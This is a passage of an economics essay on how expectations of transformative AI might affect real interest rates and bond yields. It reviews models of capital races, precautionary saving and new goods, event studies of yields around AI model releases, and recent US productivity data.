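One exception occurs if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. If growth raises everyone's consumption equally, an extra dollar is as valuable as before, so people have no reason to save less. Another exception, discussed below, involves new goods. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

The theory applies to long-term rates. Over a year or two, high real rates often coincide with low growth instead, because prices and wages adjust slowly and a central bank that sets real rates too high slows the economy. Over ten years or more, prices have time to adjust.

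Shares are a worse guide to expected growth than bonds, because faster growth raises both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them. Suppose a share's dividends grow with the economy forever, ρ is 1% and there is no risk. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel, and the share is worth 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 10%. If γ is 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% lowers the share's value from 33 times its dividend to 9 times. A rising stock market is therefore weak evidence that investors expect much faster growth in the whole economy, though it may show that they expect certain firms to do well.

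A risk of extinction raises the safe rate because nobody would be left to collect on the bond, but a risk of a disaster that people survive lowers it. As Andrews and Farboodi note, a bond that still pays is most valuable to people who have lost nearly everything else. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point to the rate, while a 1% yearly chance that consumption halves, with governments still honouring their bonds, subtracts about three points if γ is 2. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which combines two outcomes that could move interest rates in opposite directions.

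### A bond's price averages over scenarios

The figures of 11% and 31% are for an economy in which fast growth is certain. Investors today could at most think it possible, and a possibility moves long-term yields much less than one might expect. The following example shows why, using the values above (ρ at 1%, γ at 1) and probabilities chosen for convenience, not as estimates of what anyone believes.

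Take a bond that pays $100 in thirty years, after inflation. If growth is certain to stay at 2%, the safe rate is 3% throughout and the bond is worth $40.66 today. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% after ten years and stays there. In that scenario the safe rate is 3% for ten years and 11% for the next twenty, and the same $100 is worth only $8.21 today. Buyers don't know which scenario will occur, so the price is an average of the two:

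0.8 × $40.66 + 0.2 × $8.21 = $34.17

That price implies a yield of about 3.6%, so a one-in-five chance of an unprecedented acceleration in economic growth raises the thirty-year yield by less than 0.6 percentage points. The probability-weighted average of the two scenarios' yields, 3% and 8.3%, is 4.1%. The bond's yield is lower because buyers average prices, and most of the average price comes from the 3% scenario, where the bond is worth more.

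The increase in yields is also limited. A bond's value cannot fall below zero, however fast growth becomes, so an outcome with probability p can lower its price by at most the fraction p. That outcome can therefore add at most −ln(1 − p)/30 to a thirty-year yield, which is 0.74 percentage points when p is 20%. Extinction before the bond pays out would add the full amount. So would abundance so complete that everyone has what Andrews and Farboodi call "unconstrained consumption possibilities", because an extra payment would then be worth nothing.

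| Chance of the jump to 10% growth | Thirty-year yield | The most that any outcome this likely could add |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 3.6% | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 4.7% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 6.4% | 5.4 points |
| 100% | 8.3% | no limit |

Low yields are thus good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of fast growth within a decade or so, but poor evidence that they give it less than a 10% or 20% chance. Near-certainty would make yields unmistakably high, whereas a chance of that size would raise them by only a fraction of a percentage point, which is easily lost among changes in government borrowing, inflation risk and the supply of savings. In their 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. The arithmetic supports this if it means that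 investors didn't expect transformative AI by then, but it doesn't show that they considered it very unlikely.

Yields are also a weak guide to how fast the growth would be. If the 20% scenario brought growth of 30% instead of 10%, the yield would rise only from 3.58% to 3.74%, because the bond was already almost worthless in that scenario. Bad scenarios also affect yields more than good ones. Suppose investors expect growth of 10% in the boom but also see a 10% chance that growth stops altogether after ten years, leaving a 70% chance of growth at 2%. The yield then falls from 3.58% to 3.4%, so a stagnation half as likely as the boom cancels a third of the boom's effect.

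Comparing bonds of different lengths reveals forward rates, the rates investors implicitly demand for each single future year. A rise and then a decline in forward rates soon after the expected arrival of transformative AI would be a clearer sign that investors expect it than the average yield over thirty years. In the example, the ten-year yield doesn't change, because nothing happens before the bond pays out. The forward rate jumps from 3% to 4.6% just after year ten, then declines to 3.8% by year twenty and 3.4% by year thirty.

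### A race to own capital

The models discussed so far assume that everyone shares in the growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published two models in which people might not. The safe interest rate rises in one and falls in the other.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which transformative AI arrives at an unknown date. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human labour. The income that used to be wages goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owned when the AI arrived. In the baseline case, shares are proportional to capital, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

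Everyone therefore has a reason to buy capital before transformative AI arrives. A household that lends its money instead will have a smaller claim on the new economy, so it demands a high interest rate to compensate. Maresca calculates rates under two sets of beliefs about the arrival date, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on forecasts from the website Metaculus, which put more weight on arrival in the next few years.

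| | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| No race, Cotra's dates | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| No race, Metaculus dates | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Proportional race, Cotra's dates | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Proportional race, Metaculus dates | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The rows without a race follow Chow and colleagues' argument but leave out extinction. Without a race, the one-year rate hardly moves, because arrival within the next year is unlikely, while the thirty-year rate at least doubles from about 2.8%. With a race, even the one-year rate is 10% to 16%. A fiercer race, in which a small lead in wealth brings a much larger share of AI labour, raises the one-year rate on Metaculus dates only to 18.5%.

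The return on capital, by contrast, falls, because households in the race save so much that machines become plentiful and each one earns less. They accept the lower return because they want the claim that comes with the capital. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gives up consumption to get ahead but nobody gains on the others because they all do the same.

Two features of the model make its numbers less reliable. First, households begin by saving about 80% of national output, which Maresca himself calls extreme and which people with rent to pay could not do. Second, the model assumes that only capital, not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If bonds counted equally, people would have no reason to demand a higher return for holding them, so the interest rate would equal the return on capital, which the rush to save is driving down. Competition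 for AI labour therefore raises the safe rate only if bonds don't count towards a household's share. The assumption seems reasonable if owners of AI companies keep what their machines earn, but less so if governments divide the gains among citizens according to their total wealth.

### Workers who can only save in safe assets

Maresca's later model gives the opposite result. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when firms adopt AI very quickly.

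In Andrews and Farboodi's account, the mechanism depends on who buys bonds. The g in the formula is the growth in consumption that bond buyers expect for themselves. If they are workers who own few or no shares, AI may threaten their wages without giving them any of the profits. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, workers who expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year will hold bonds that pay no interest, even if the economy grows by 11%. Uncertainty about their jobs further lowers the rate they will accept.

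For the safe rate to stay near zero, the owners of capital must also be unwilling or unable to borrow heavily. Otherwise they would borrow at 0% to earn 20%, and their demand would push the rate up. They may be unwilling because they see the 20% return as a gamble that could ruin them, or unable because lenders limit how much they can borrow. Both happen in real markets, but wealthy people and institutions hold large amounts of shares and bonds. If these investors expected AI to make them much richer, they would sell bonds that paid nothing. A near-zero rate is therefore most plausible when the gains are concentrated and very uncertain, and becomes less plausible as more bondholders own a share of the growth.

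A third model also separates the safe rate from the return on risky assets, but it makes AI shares look like insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors fear a sudden advance in AI that displaces their own consumption. Shares in AI companies would pay off at exactly that moment, so investors pay extra for them and accept a lower average return. Most AI capital is privately owned and they cannot buy it, which leaves them underinsured and the listed shares more expensive still. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this kind of fear could raise the price of bonds at the same time, which means lower yields. (AI agents wrote the paper itself, and Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board wrote its preface.)

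Low yields on US government debt could reflect expectations of faster growth. Such growth would bring in more tax revenue and make a default less likely, so buyers might accept a lower yield. The yield would then fall because the debt had become safer, and the risk-free rate need not have changed.

### High rates during the boom, lower rates afterwards

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2025), Ricardo Caballero of MIT distinguishes the years in which firms build AI systems from the economy that results. In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, and more income goes to the owners of capital. These owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Their savings eventually lower the interest rate, which can support a larger stock of capital. The economy therefore has two stable states, one with little AI capital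 and one with a lot.

If investors price everything correctly, the economy stays at the first resting point. It reaches the second only if they overestimate the return on capital for a while. Their optimism raises share prices, which leads firms to invest, and the demand for funds pushes up the interest rate. Actual returns on capital are low during these years because investors are paying for an extra return that they don't receive. Their optimism fades as the evidence comes in. If firms have installed enough capital by then, the economy continues to the second resting point. Otherwise, prices crash and the economy returns to the first.

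The figures in the paper are illustrations that Caballero did not fit to data. Their underlying values give an interest rate of about 3.0% at the first resting point and 2.6% at the second. The fall is small, and because both economies have stopped growing, it is a level effect. The result shows how a richer economy with more unequal ownership could have lower rates, but it doesn't show what would happen if growth stayed at 10%. In that case the γg term would push rates up for as long as the growth lasted, and rates would fall only if the savings of the rich outweighed it.

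Andrews and Farboodi mention Caballero's model as a possible reason why good news about AI could lower bond yields. It fits only in part, because Caballero predicts higher rates while the boom lasts and lower rates only at the end of the process. A thirty-year bond covers both periods, so its yield would fall today only if investors expected a short boom or a large drop in rates after it.

### Growth in new things

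A different objection applies even if everyone shares in the growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on economist Tyler Cowen's blog, replies to Chow and colleagues that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of what people already buy, or it can mean things that nobody could buy before. People who expect to own three cars instead of one have little reason to save for the third, but they would have a strong reason to save for a treatment they expect in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years.

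Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could stop faster growth from raising the real interest rate. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the appendix to the 2026 version lists new goods among the reasons yields could stay flat or fall as expected growth rises.

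In a milder case, new goods would mean that doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by only 20%, instead of the 50% that a γ of 1 implies. This is equivalent to a γ of 0.32, and growth of 10% would then give a safe rate of 4.2% instead of 11%. The return on capital would also be low, since this argument does not depend on risk or on who owns the machines.

The strength of this objection depends on the price of the new goods. People save for a future purchase only if it will be expensive compared with their future income. If AI makes the new treatment as cheap as aspirin, someone who expects to be ten times richer can pay for it without saving now, and the standard argument holds. New goods that stay scarce, such as a place in a small clinic or an early trip to another planet, would weaken the standard argument most.

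### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several mechanisms can produce the same bond yield, so the yield alone is not enough to identify which one is operating. The mechanisms differ more in the gap they imply between the safe rate and the return on capital.

| Mechanism | Safe rate | Return on capital | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that everyone shares | Rises | Rises with it | Richer people value an extra dollar less |
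| Race to own capital | Rises to 10–16% | Falls as machines become plentiful | Owning bonds gives no claim on AI labour |
| Workers who hold only safe assets | Falls to near zero | Rises above 20% | Bond buyers gain little from growth, and owners cannot or will not borrow much more |
| Speculative investment boom | Rises, then ends slightly lower | Low while the boom lasts | Owners save more as they get richer |
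| New goods | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | The new goods are expensive |

The safe rate could be low because investors expect nothing unusual from AI, because workers are saving out of fear for their jobs, or because people are saving to buy new goods. If the fear of job losses were the reason, shares would have to offer far higher expected returns than bonds, as in Maresca's second model. Expected returns are hard to observe, because a high share price can mean either that investors expect large profits or that they will accept a low return. Data on who buys bonds would be more direct evidence. If households with large holdings of AI shares were also buying long-term bonds at low yields, Maresca's explanation would be much weaker. If most of the buyers were people who live on their wages, or pension funds acting for them, yields could be low even if people widely expected very fast growth.

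## Bond prices: what investors appear to expect from AI

Ten-year US inflation-linked bonds yielded about 1.7% in September 2025, and thirty-year ones close to 2.5%. With the values from the earlier example (ρ at 1%, γ at 1), investors certain of 10% growth from the mid-2030s would have demanded 8.3% on the thirty-year bond, so the market clearly wasn't certain of such a boom. But the same formula gives 3% for an economy that keeps growing at 2%, which is more than either bond paid. The half-point gap between that 3% and the thirty-year yield is about as large as the effect of a one-in-five chance of the boom, so nobody can infer the probability of a boom from a yield of 2.5%.

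The ten-year yield started 2020 near zero. Chow and colleagues put it at 1.6% at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and it peaked at around 2.5% in the autumn of 2023 before falling back. After almost three years of fast progress in AI, the yield was about where it had been at the end of 2022. Nearly all of the net rise came before most investors had thought much about AI, and much of it came while the Federal Reserve was raising its policy rate quickly to fight inflation. In June 2026, talk of further Fed rate rises was pushing real rates up, according to Syz Group's *A hawkish Fed sends shockwaves in rates and inflation expectations* (2026).

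### The unexplained rise in the neutral rate

Long-term bond yields include a term premium, the extra return investors want for locking in a rate for years. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, remove this premium using four statistical models of bond prices, two of which also adjust for how hard inflation-linked bonds are to trade. Their measure of the neutral rate is the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years from now. It rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points, depending on the model, between its low point in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

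Economists usually attribute the rise to government debt or to AI. Fed officials disagree even about whether AI raises or lowers interest rates. Governor Michael Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because he expects higher productivity to increase investment and reduce saving. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, calls AI "structurally disinflationary" and thinks growing capacity will let the Fed keep rates lower without overheating the economy.

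Christensen and Rudebusch checked whether the rise in the neutral rate happened around news events. They added up how far the rate moved in the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news, 26 releases of major AI models and the Fed's policy meetings.

| Days counted, from the low point to September 2025 | Change in the neutral rate (average of four models) |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points |
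| Around budget news | +23 |
| Around AI releases | −28 |
| Around Fed meetings | −23 |

Budget news explains about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate, and Christensen and Rudebusch think even this share is probably too high because they counted so many events. They estimate that each extra 1% of GDP in projected debt added at most 1.5 basis points to the neutral rate, and official projections of federal debt ten years ahead grew by about 20% of GDP over the period. Around AI releases, the neutral rate fell in all four models.

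The rise on other days was therefore larger than the total rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Neutral rates have risen in many countries, so they suggest looking for a global cause, such as the partial retreat from free trade and free movement of capital. Investors could also have changed their minds about AI gradually, through earnings calls or their own use of the products, and three-day windows would miss that. But this probably does not explain most of the rise, because it happened mainly between 2021 and 2023.

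### Do growth expectations move real yields?

Bond yields can reflect what investors expect from AI only if growth expectations affect yields in practice as well as in theory. Chow and colleagues tested this in the 2023 version of their paper, using forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years that the firm Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters in 89 countries. For 14 countries, Chow and colleagues took real yields directly from inflation-linked bonds. For the larger group, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. In both cases they subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against default.

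When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real yields rose by about half a point on average. The estimates range from 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the kind of bond, the measure of growth and whether changes are measured from one survey to the next or over two or five years. Almost all the estimates are statistically significant, but changes in growth expectations account for at most a tenth of the variation in yield changes.

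In the standard formula, this half a point is an estimate of γ, at the bottom of the range that economists usually assume. If γ is that low, a 20% chance of the boom would add only 0.4 points to a thirty-year yield, instead of almost 0.6. The estimate may be too low, since errors in measuring expectations tend to weaken an estimated link. Chow and colleagues also dropped every case in which forecasters revised expected growth by more than half a point between surveys, to keep outliers from distorting the results. Applying the estimate to a jump from 2% to 10% therefore extends it far beyond the data.

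In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds have also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Chow and colleagues note that the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so their charts contain far fewer independent observations than points. Based on the fitted line, the American yield at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, but they say this takes the line "far too seriously".

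Several earlier studies found a weak link, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues think those studies measured real rates badly. Most started from ordinary bonds and estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which fails when inflation is changing direction. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7%, and this method would have projected that rate forward, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Some studies used short-term rates, for which central bank policy can reverse the relationship. Very long historical series are also a problem because old government bonds were risky. Yields in one such series jump during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared default. These are good reasons to prefer the newer data from inflation-linked bonds, but those bonds have existed for only a few decades, with no growth boom like the one transformative AI might cause.

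The evidence that extinction risk would raise rates is less direct. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies, which Chow and colleagues review, support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. But they concern individual deaths, and a person who expects to die may still save for children who will outlive her.

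### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi avoid the baseline problem by studying changes in yields instead of their levels. If investors take transformative AI seriously, they should learn something from a new model's release about how soon it will arrive, and long-term yields should move. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The simplest theory predicts that yields would have risen if investors had come to expect faster growth.

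Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether falls of this size could be chance. Their permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and measures how yields moved around them. It repeats this 5,000 times. If very few of the random sets of dates produce a fall as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that labs release models on effectively random days within a year. That could be wrong if, for example, one lab's release prompts another's, so a second test keeps the real dates and shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days.

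Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how forecasts on the website Metaculus changed around them. Volunteers there predict when the first general AI system will appear. Their median date moved earlier near the time of 17 releases and later near the time of 13. The table shows p-values, corrected for testing many maturities at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases and yields were unrelated.

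| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

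The sliding test needs months of data after each release, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025, which reduces its power to detect an effect.

Yields fell clearly when forecasters thought AI was arriving sooner, but showed no clear change when forecasters thought it was arriving later. This contrast doesn't prove that the two groups of releases differ. A more direct check is to rank all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compare the rankings. Over the shorter window, the rankings match well, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. Over the longer window, the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be chance.

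Oddly, yields didn't rise around the releases when the forecast date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news for AI. On another Metaculus question, about whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "later" releases and 1.3 points around the "earlier" ones. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast soon passed 95% and had little room left to rise.

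Christensen and Rudebusch criticise the long windows because they include a lot of unrelated news, but find the same pattern with three-day windows. Ten-year inflation-linked yields fell by 1.29 basis points a day around releases and rose on average on all other days. Over the 75 days counted around releases, the fall adds up to almost one percentage point. It is only marginally significant, but it makes the result harder to dismiss as a product of long windows.

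### From yields to beliefs

To infer investors' beliefs from these falls, Andrews and Farboodi apply the standard formula, r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²s², to the rates that investors demand for years beyond the next ten, when any effect of AI on long-run growth should have begun. These forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. If γ is 2, a fall of 0.049 points in g, expected yearly consumption growth, would explain this drop. So would a fall of 0.098 points in m, which here is the yearly probability of any event that makes a bond worthless to its owner, whether extinction or limitless abundance.

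The formula also includes uncertainty, the s² term. Greater uncertainty lowers rates because people save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi separate this effect from the other two by comparing horizons. If investors had become less sure of the long-run growth rate, their uncertainty about income would increase with the horizon, so the most distant rates would have fallen furthest. Instead, rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon from eleven to twenty years, so in this model greater uncertainty explains little of the fall.

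A change in m cannot be the whole explanation either. Neither ordinary nor inflation-linked bonds are useful to someone who is dead or already has everything, so a lower chance of either outcome should raise both prices in the same proportion. But at maturities of nine years or more, ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

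Over 30 releases, the estimates add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. Neither total is believable as a net change in beliefs. The first would remove most of the 2% growth that Americans are used to. The second would require investors to have started with a probability of at least 2.93% a year, which alone would have added almost three points to real yields at a time when the ten-year yield was 1.6%. The totals aren't impossible, because news between releases may have pushed beliefs back the other way. But Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and several of the model's assumptions implausible. More likely, the formula omits something important about who buys bonds or why.

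### How the result changed, and which releases count

The September 2025 version covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. In its abstract, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls in yields as lower expected consumption growth, a lower probability of extreme outcomes, or both. Many readers took this to mean that investors didn't believe in transformative AI, and the blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract and answered the question in the paper's title with "No". Yields still fall in the 2026 version, but because the falls cluster around good news about AI, Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may well take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and they no longer treat lower expected growth as the leading explanation.

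The estimated effect of each release has also shrunk. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that the 2025 version implies a total drop of about three percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. The new version implies almost the same total from 30 dates, only 13 of them in 2023 and 2024. The method also changed, so the comparison is rough, but early estimates from small samples often turn out too large.

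Björkegren's own study raises a more serious difficulty. Almost all the models on the original list were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company Alibaba. The larger list has 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, about half of them open. Over windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points for closed models and rose by roughly ten for open ones. The 47 releases together had no clear effect on yields.

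The evidence that yields rise around open releases is weaker than the evidence that open and closed releases differ, because some tests cannot distinguish the rise from the general trend in yields. Björkegren found no comparable difference between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open ones. Whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later also made no difference, which fits poorly with the pattern that Andrews and Farboodi consider central. When they added 14 releases by Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the "earlier" group, but the result was less statistically significant.

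Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if yields respond to them in opposite ways, investors are probably reacting to something other than the pace of technical progress. Björkegren suggests that they may be reacting to who will receive the profits, or to how much firms will need to borrow. A company that adopts an open model may borrow to build its own computing cluster, and the extra demand for credit would raise rates.

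### Which explanation fits

Lower expected growth would explain falling yields, but investors would have to become more pessimistic about the economy just as forecasters bring forward the arrival of general AI. That is possible if investors expect AI to destroy more income than it creates, though few of the growth models support this. Yields could also fall because investors see extreme outcomes as less likely, but faster progress would more naturally raise the odds of both catastrophe and abundance. Investors might lower those odds if they took each new AI model as evidence that advanced AI was safe, but nothing in the data suggests they did.

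Precautionary saving fits the fall in rates better, and the test that appears to rule it out covers only uncertainty about the growth rate of the whole economy. A worker's risk of losing her job is a separate risk, which in Chow and colleagues' benchmark case lowers the interest rate by a fixed amount, whatever the growth rate. If news about AI raised this risk permanently, rates could fall equally at all horizons, as Andrews and Farboodi found. However, Christensen and Rudebusch see no sign of more precautionary saving in the broader data on saving rates.

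Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have suggested, according to Andrews and Farboodi, that government debt has become safer. This has some support, as the asset manager PIMCO estimates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that lower term premiums account for around half of the fall in yields. But the price of insurance against a US default over five years hardly moved around the releases, even though five-year yields fell. Corporate bond yields fell too, by enough that the gap between them and government yields didn't widen, as it should have if only the government had become a safer borrower. Default risk also doesn't explain the part of the fall that comes from lower expected future short-term rates.

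Explanations based on who owns which assets best match the direction in which yields moved. Faster AI progress lowers yields in Maresca's second model because the people who buy bonds gain little from it, and in Caballero's model because the wealthy save much of what they gain. Either mechanism could help explain Björkegren's result if closed models concentrate profits in a few firms and open ones spread them. But this explanation was proposed after the data were seen. Also, if releases of closed models shifted expected wealth towards the owners of AI, the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the labs, might be expected to rise, yet Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia or in the S&P 500. This is a weak test, because share prices swing so much that a modest effect could be invisible, and three of the four labs were private companies for all or most of the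 period.

### Few events, much other news

The falls may be coincidence. There are only 30 release dates, and 16 of them are in 2025. With 30 trading days on either side of each release, the windows add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800 trading days. A typical day therefore belongs to two or more windows, and few days in 2025 are far from any release. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to divide each day's movement among the releases around it. This works properly only if every release has the same effect, which contradicts their own division of releases into good and bad news.

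Other events also move yields by much more than ten basis points. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into government bonds. In the spring of 2026, oil prices and the Fed together lowered the five-year inflation rate implied by bond prices by 43 basis points in six weeks, according to Syz Group's figures. The effects of such news average out in a sample of hundreds of events but may not in a sample of thirty.

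Andrews and Farboodi tried to rule this out. They dropped every set of one, two or three releases, and the falls in yields around good news remained, although dropping some combinations made them statistically insignificant. They controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. They also drew their random dates from days that tend to move markets, such as Fed meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions, and long-term yields still fell unusually far around the releases that brought good news. These checks make a single freak event an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out several unrelated coincidences or a tendency for labs to release models in particular market conditions.

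Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release, possibly because information about the models leaked. Outsiders sometimes see models early. The testing organisation METR had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Early access could explain a fall that starts a few days before a release. But a handful of testers seem unlikely to move one of the world's largest markets for two or three weeks, so part of the early fall may have had nothing to do with AI. On the other hand, any information that leaked before the window opened would make the measured effect too small.

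### Reading the market's opinion

The evidence on levels is more secure. Real yields would not be about 2% if investors were widely convinced that ordinary, broadly shared growth of 10% or 30% would begin within a decade or two. When Chow and colleagues first made this argument in 2023, they concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Yields reflect what investors expect, so they cannot show which is true. In March 2026, Halperin, one of Chow's two co-authors, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

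A minority of investors who confidently expect a boom can't easily correct the price, either. They can bet against thirty-year bonds and will make roughly 15% to 20% of the bonds' value if yields rise by one percentage point. But they profit only when other investors change their minds, and until then they have to keep paying the interest on the bonds they have borrowed and sold. A mistake about the 2040s could therefore last for years, whereas informed traders correct a mistake about next month's inflation within weeks.

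The evidence on changes in yields is more surprising and less settled. It suggests that government bond traders pay some attention to AI, because it is hard to see why else yields would move with Metaculus forecasts, but it doesn't show what they expect. Yields could fall after the release of a strong new model because investors fear stagnation or unemployment, are confident in the public finances, or expect a boom whose gains go to other people. Models released since December 2025 would provide a cleaner test than more work on the old sample, because Andrews and Farboodi chose their labs, windows and forecast question without knowing how yields would move around those releases.

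## Investment and productivity data: what AI has done to the economy so far

Unlike bond yields, which depend on what investors expect, productivity statistics measure what firms have already produced, and in late 2026 they show growth close to its long-run average. US output per hour worked rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By the rough conversion given earlier, transformative AI would mean growth of at least 6% to 10% a year in output per worker.

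| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour, businesses other than farms |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 4.9% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but it is a poor guide to the trend because annualising a three-month change magnifies any error about fourfold. BLS had first estimated 3.6%. Growth since 2019 is a more reliable guide. Output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle and is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The old rate was unusually low, though, so the improvement has only brought growth back to its postwar average.

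### How much of the pickup is AI

Productivity growth picked up before most firms had heard of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. ChatGPT came out three years into the current business cycle. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects older causes and that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the effect will probably become large and lasting. Most of their analysis dates from June, before the strong third quarter, but that quarter's data don't change when the pickup began.

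Other Fed research attributes much of the recent improvement in productivity to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). When demand is strong, a warehouse moves more boxes with the same staff and forklifts, so output per hour rises even though its methods haven't improved. Some of the extra investment is spending on AI. Growth accounting credits the effect of that spending to capital, so AI could be raising labour productivity without raising total factor productivity.

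Jason Furman of Harvard, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI has contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or about a tenth of the extra 5%, as Feng reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. He expects productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year, not the 10% some in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD is more sceptical. He calculates that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which then fell in early 2026. Both men spoke by July, so neither had seen the third-quarter figures.

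Some economists see AI's effects in the productivity data. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains on individual tasks were not yet visible in national statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures. The information sector is one of the first places where any productivity gains from AI should appear. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

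A broader comparison is less encouraging. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026), a Fed note from July, sorts industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services as well as information. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, whereas a strong effect from AI should have widened the gap. The two findings are compatible if the information sector is small. If a sector produces 5% of national output, a four-point rise in its productivity growth raises national growth by only 0.2 points.

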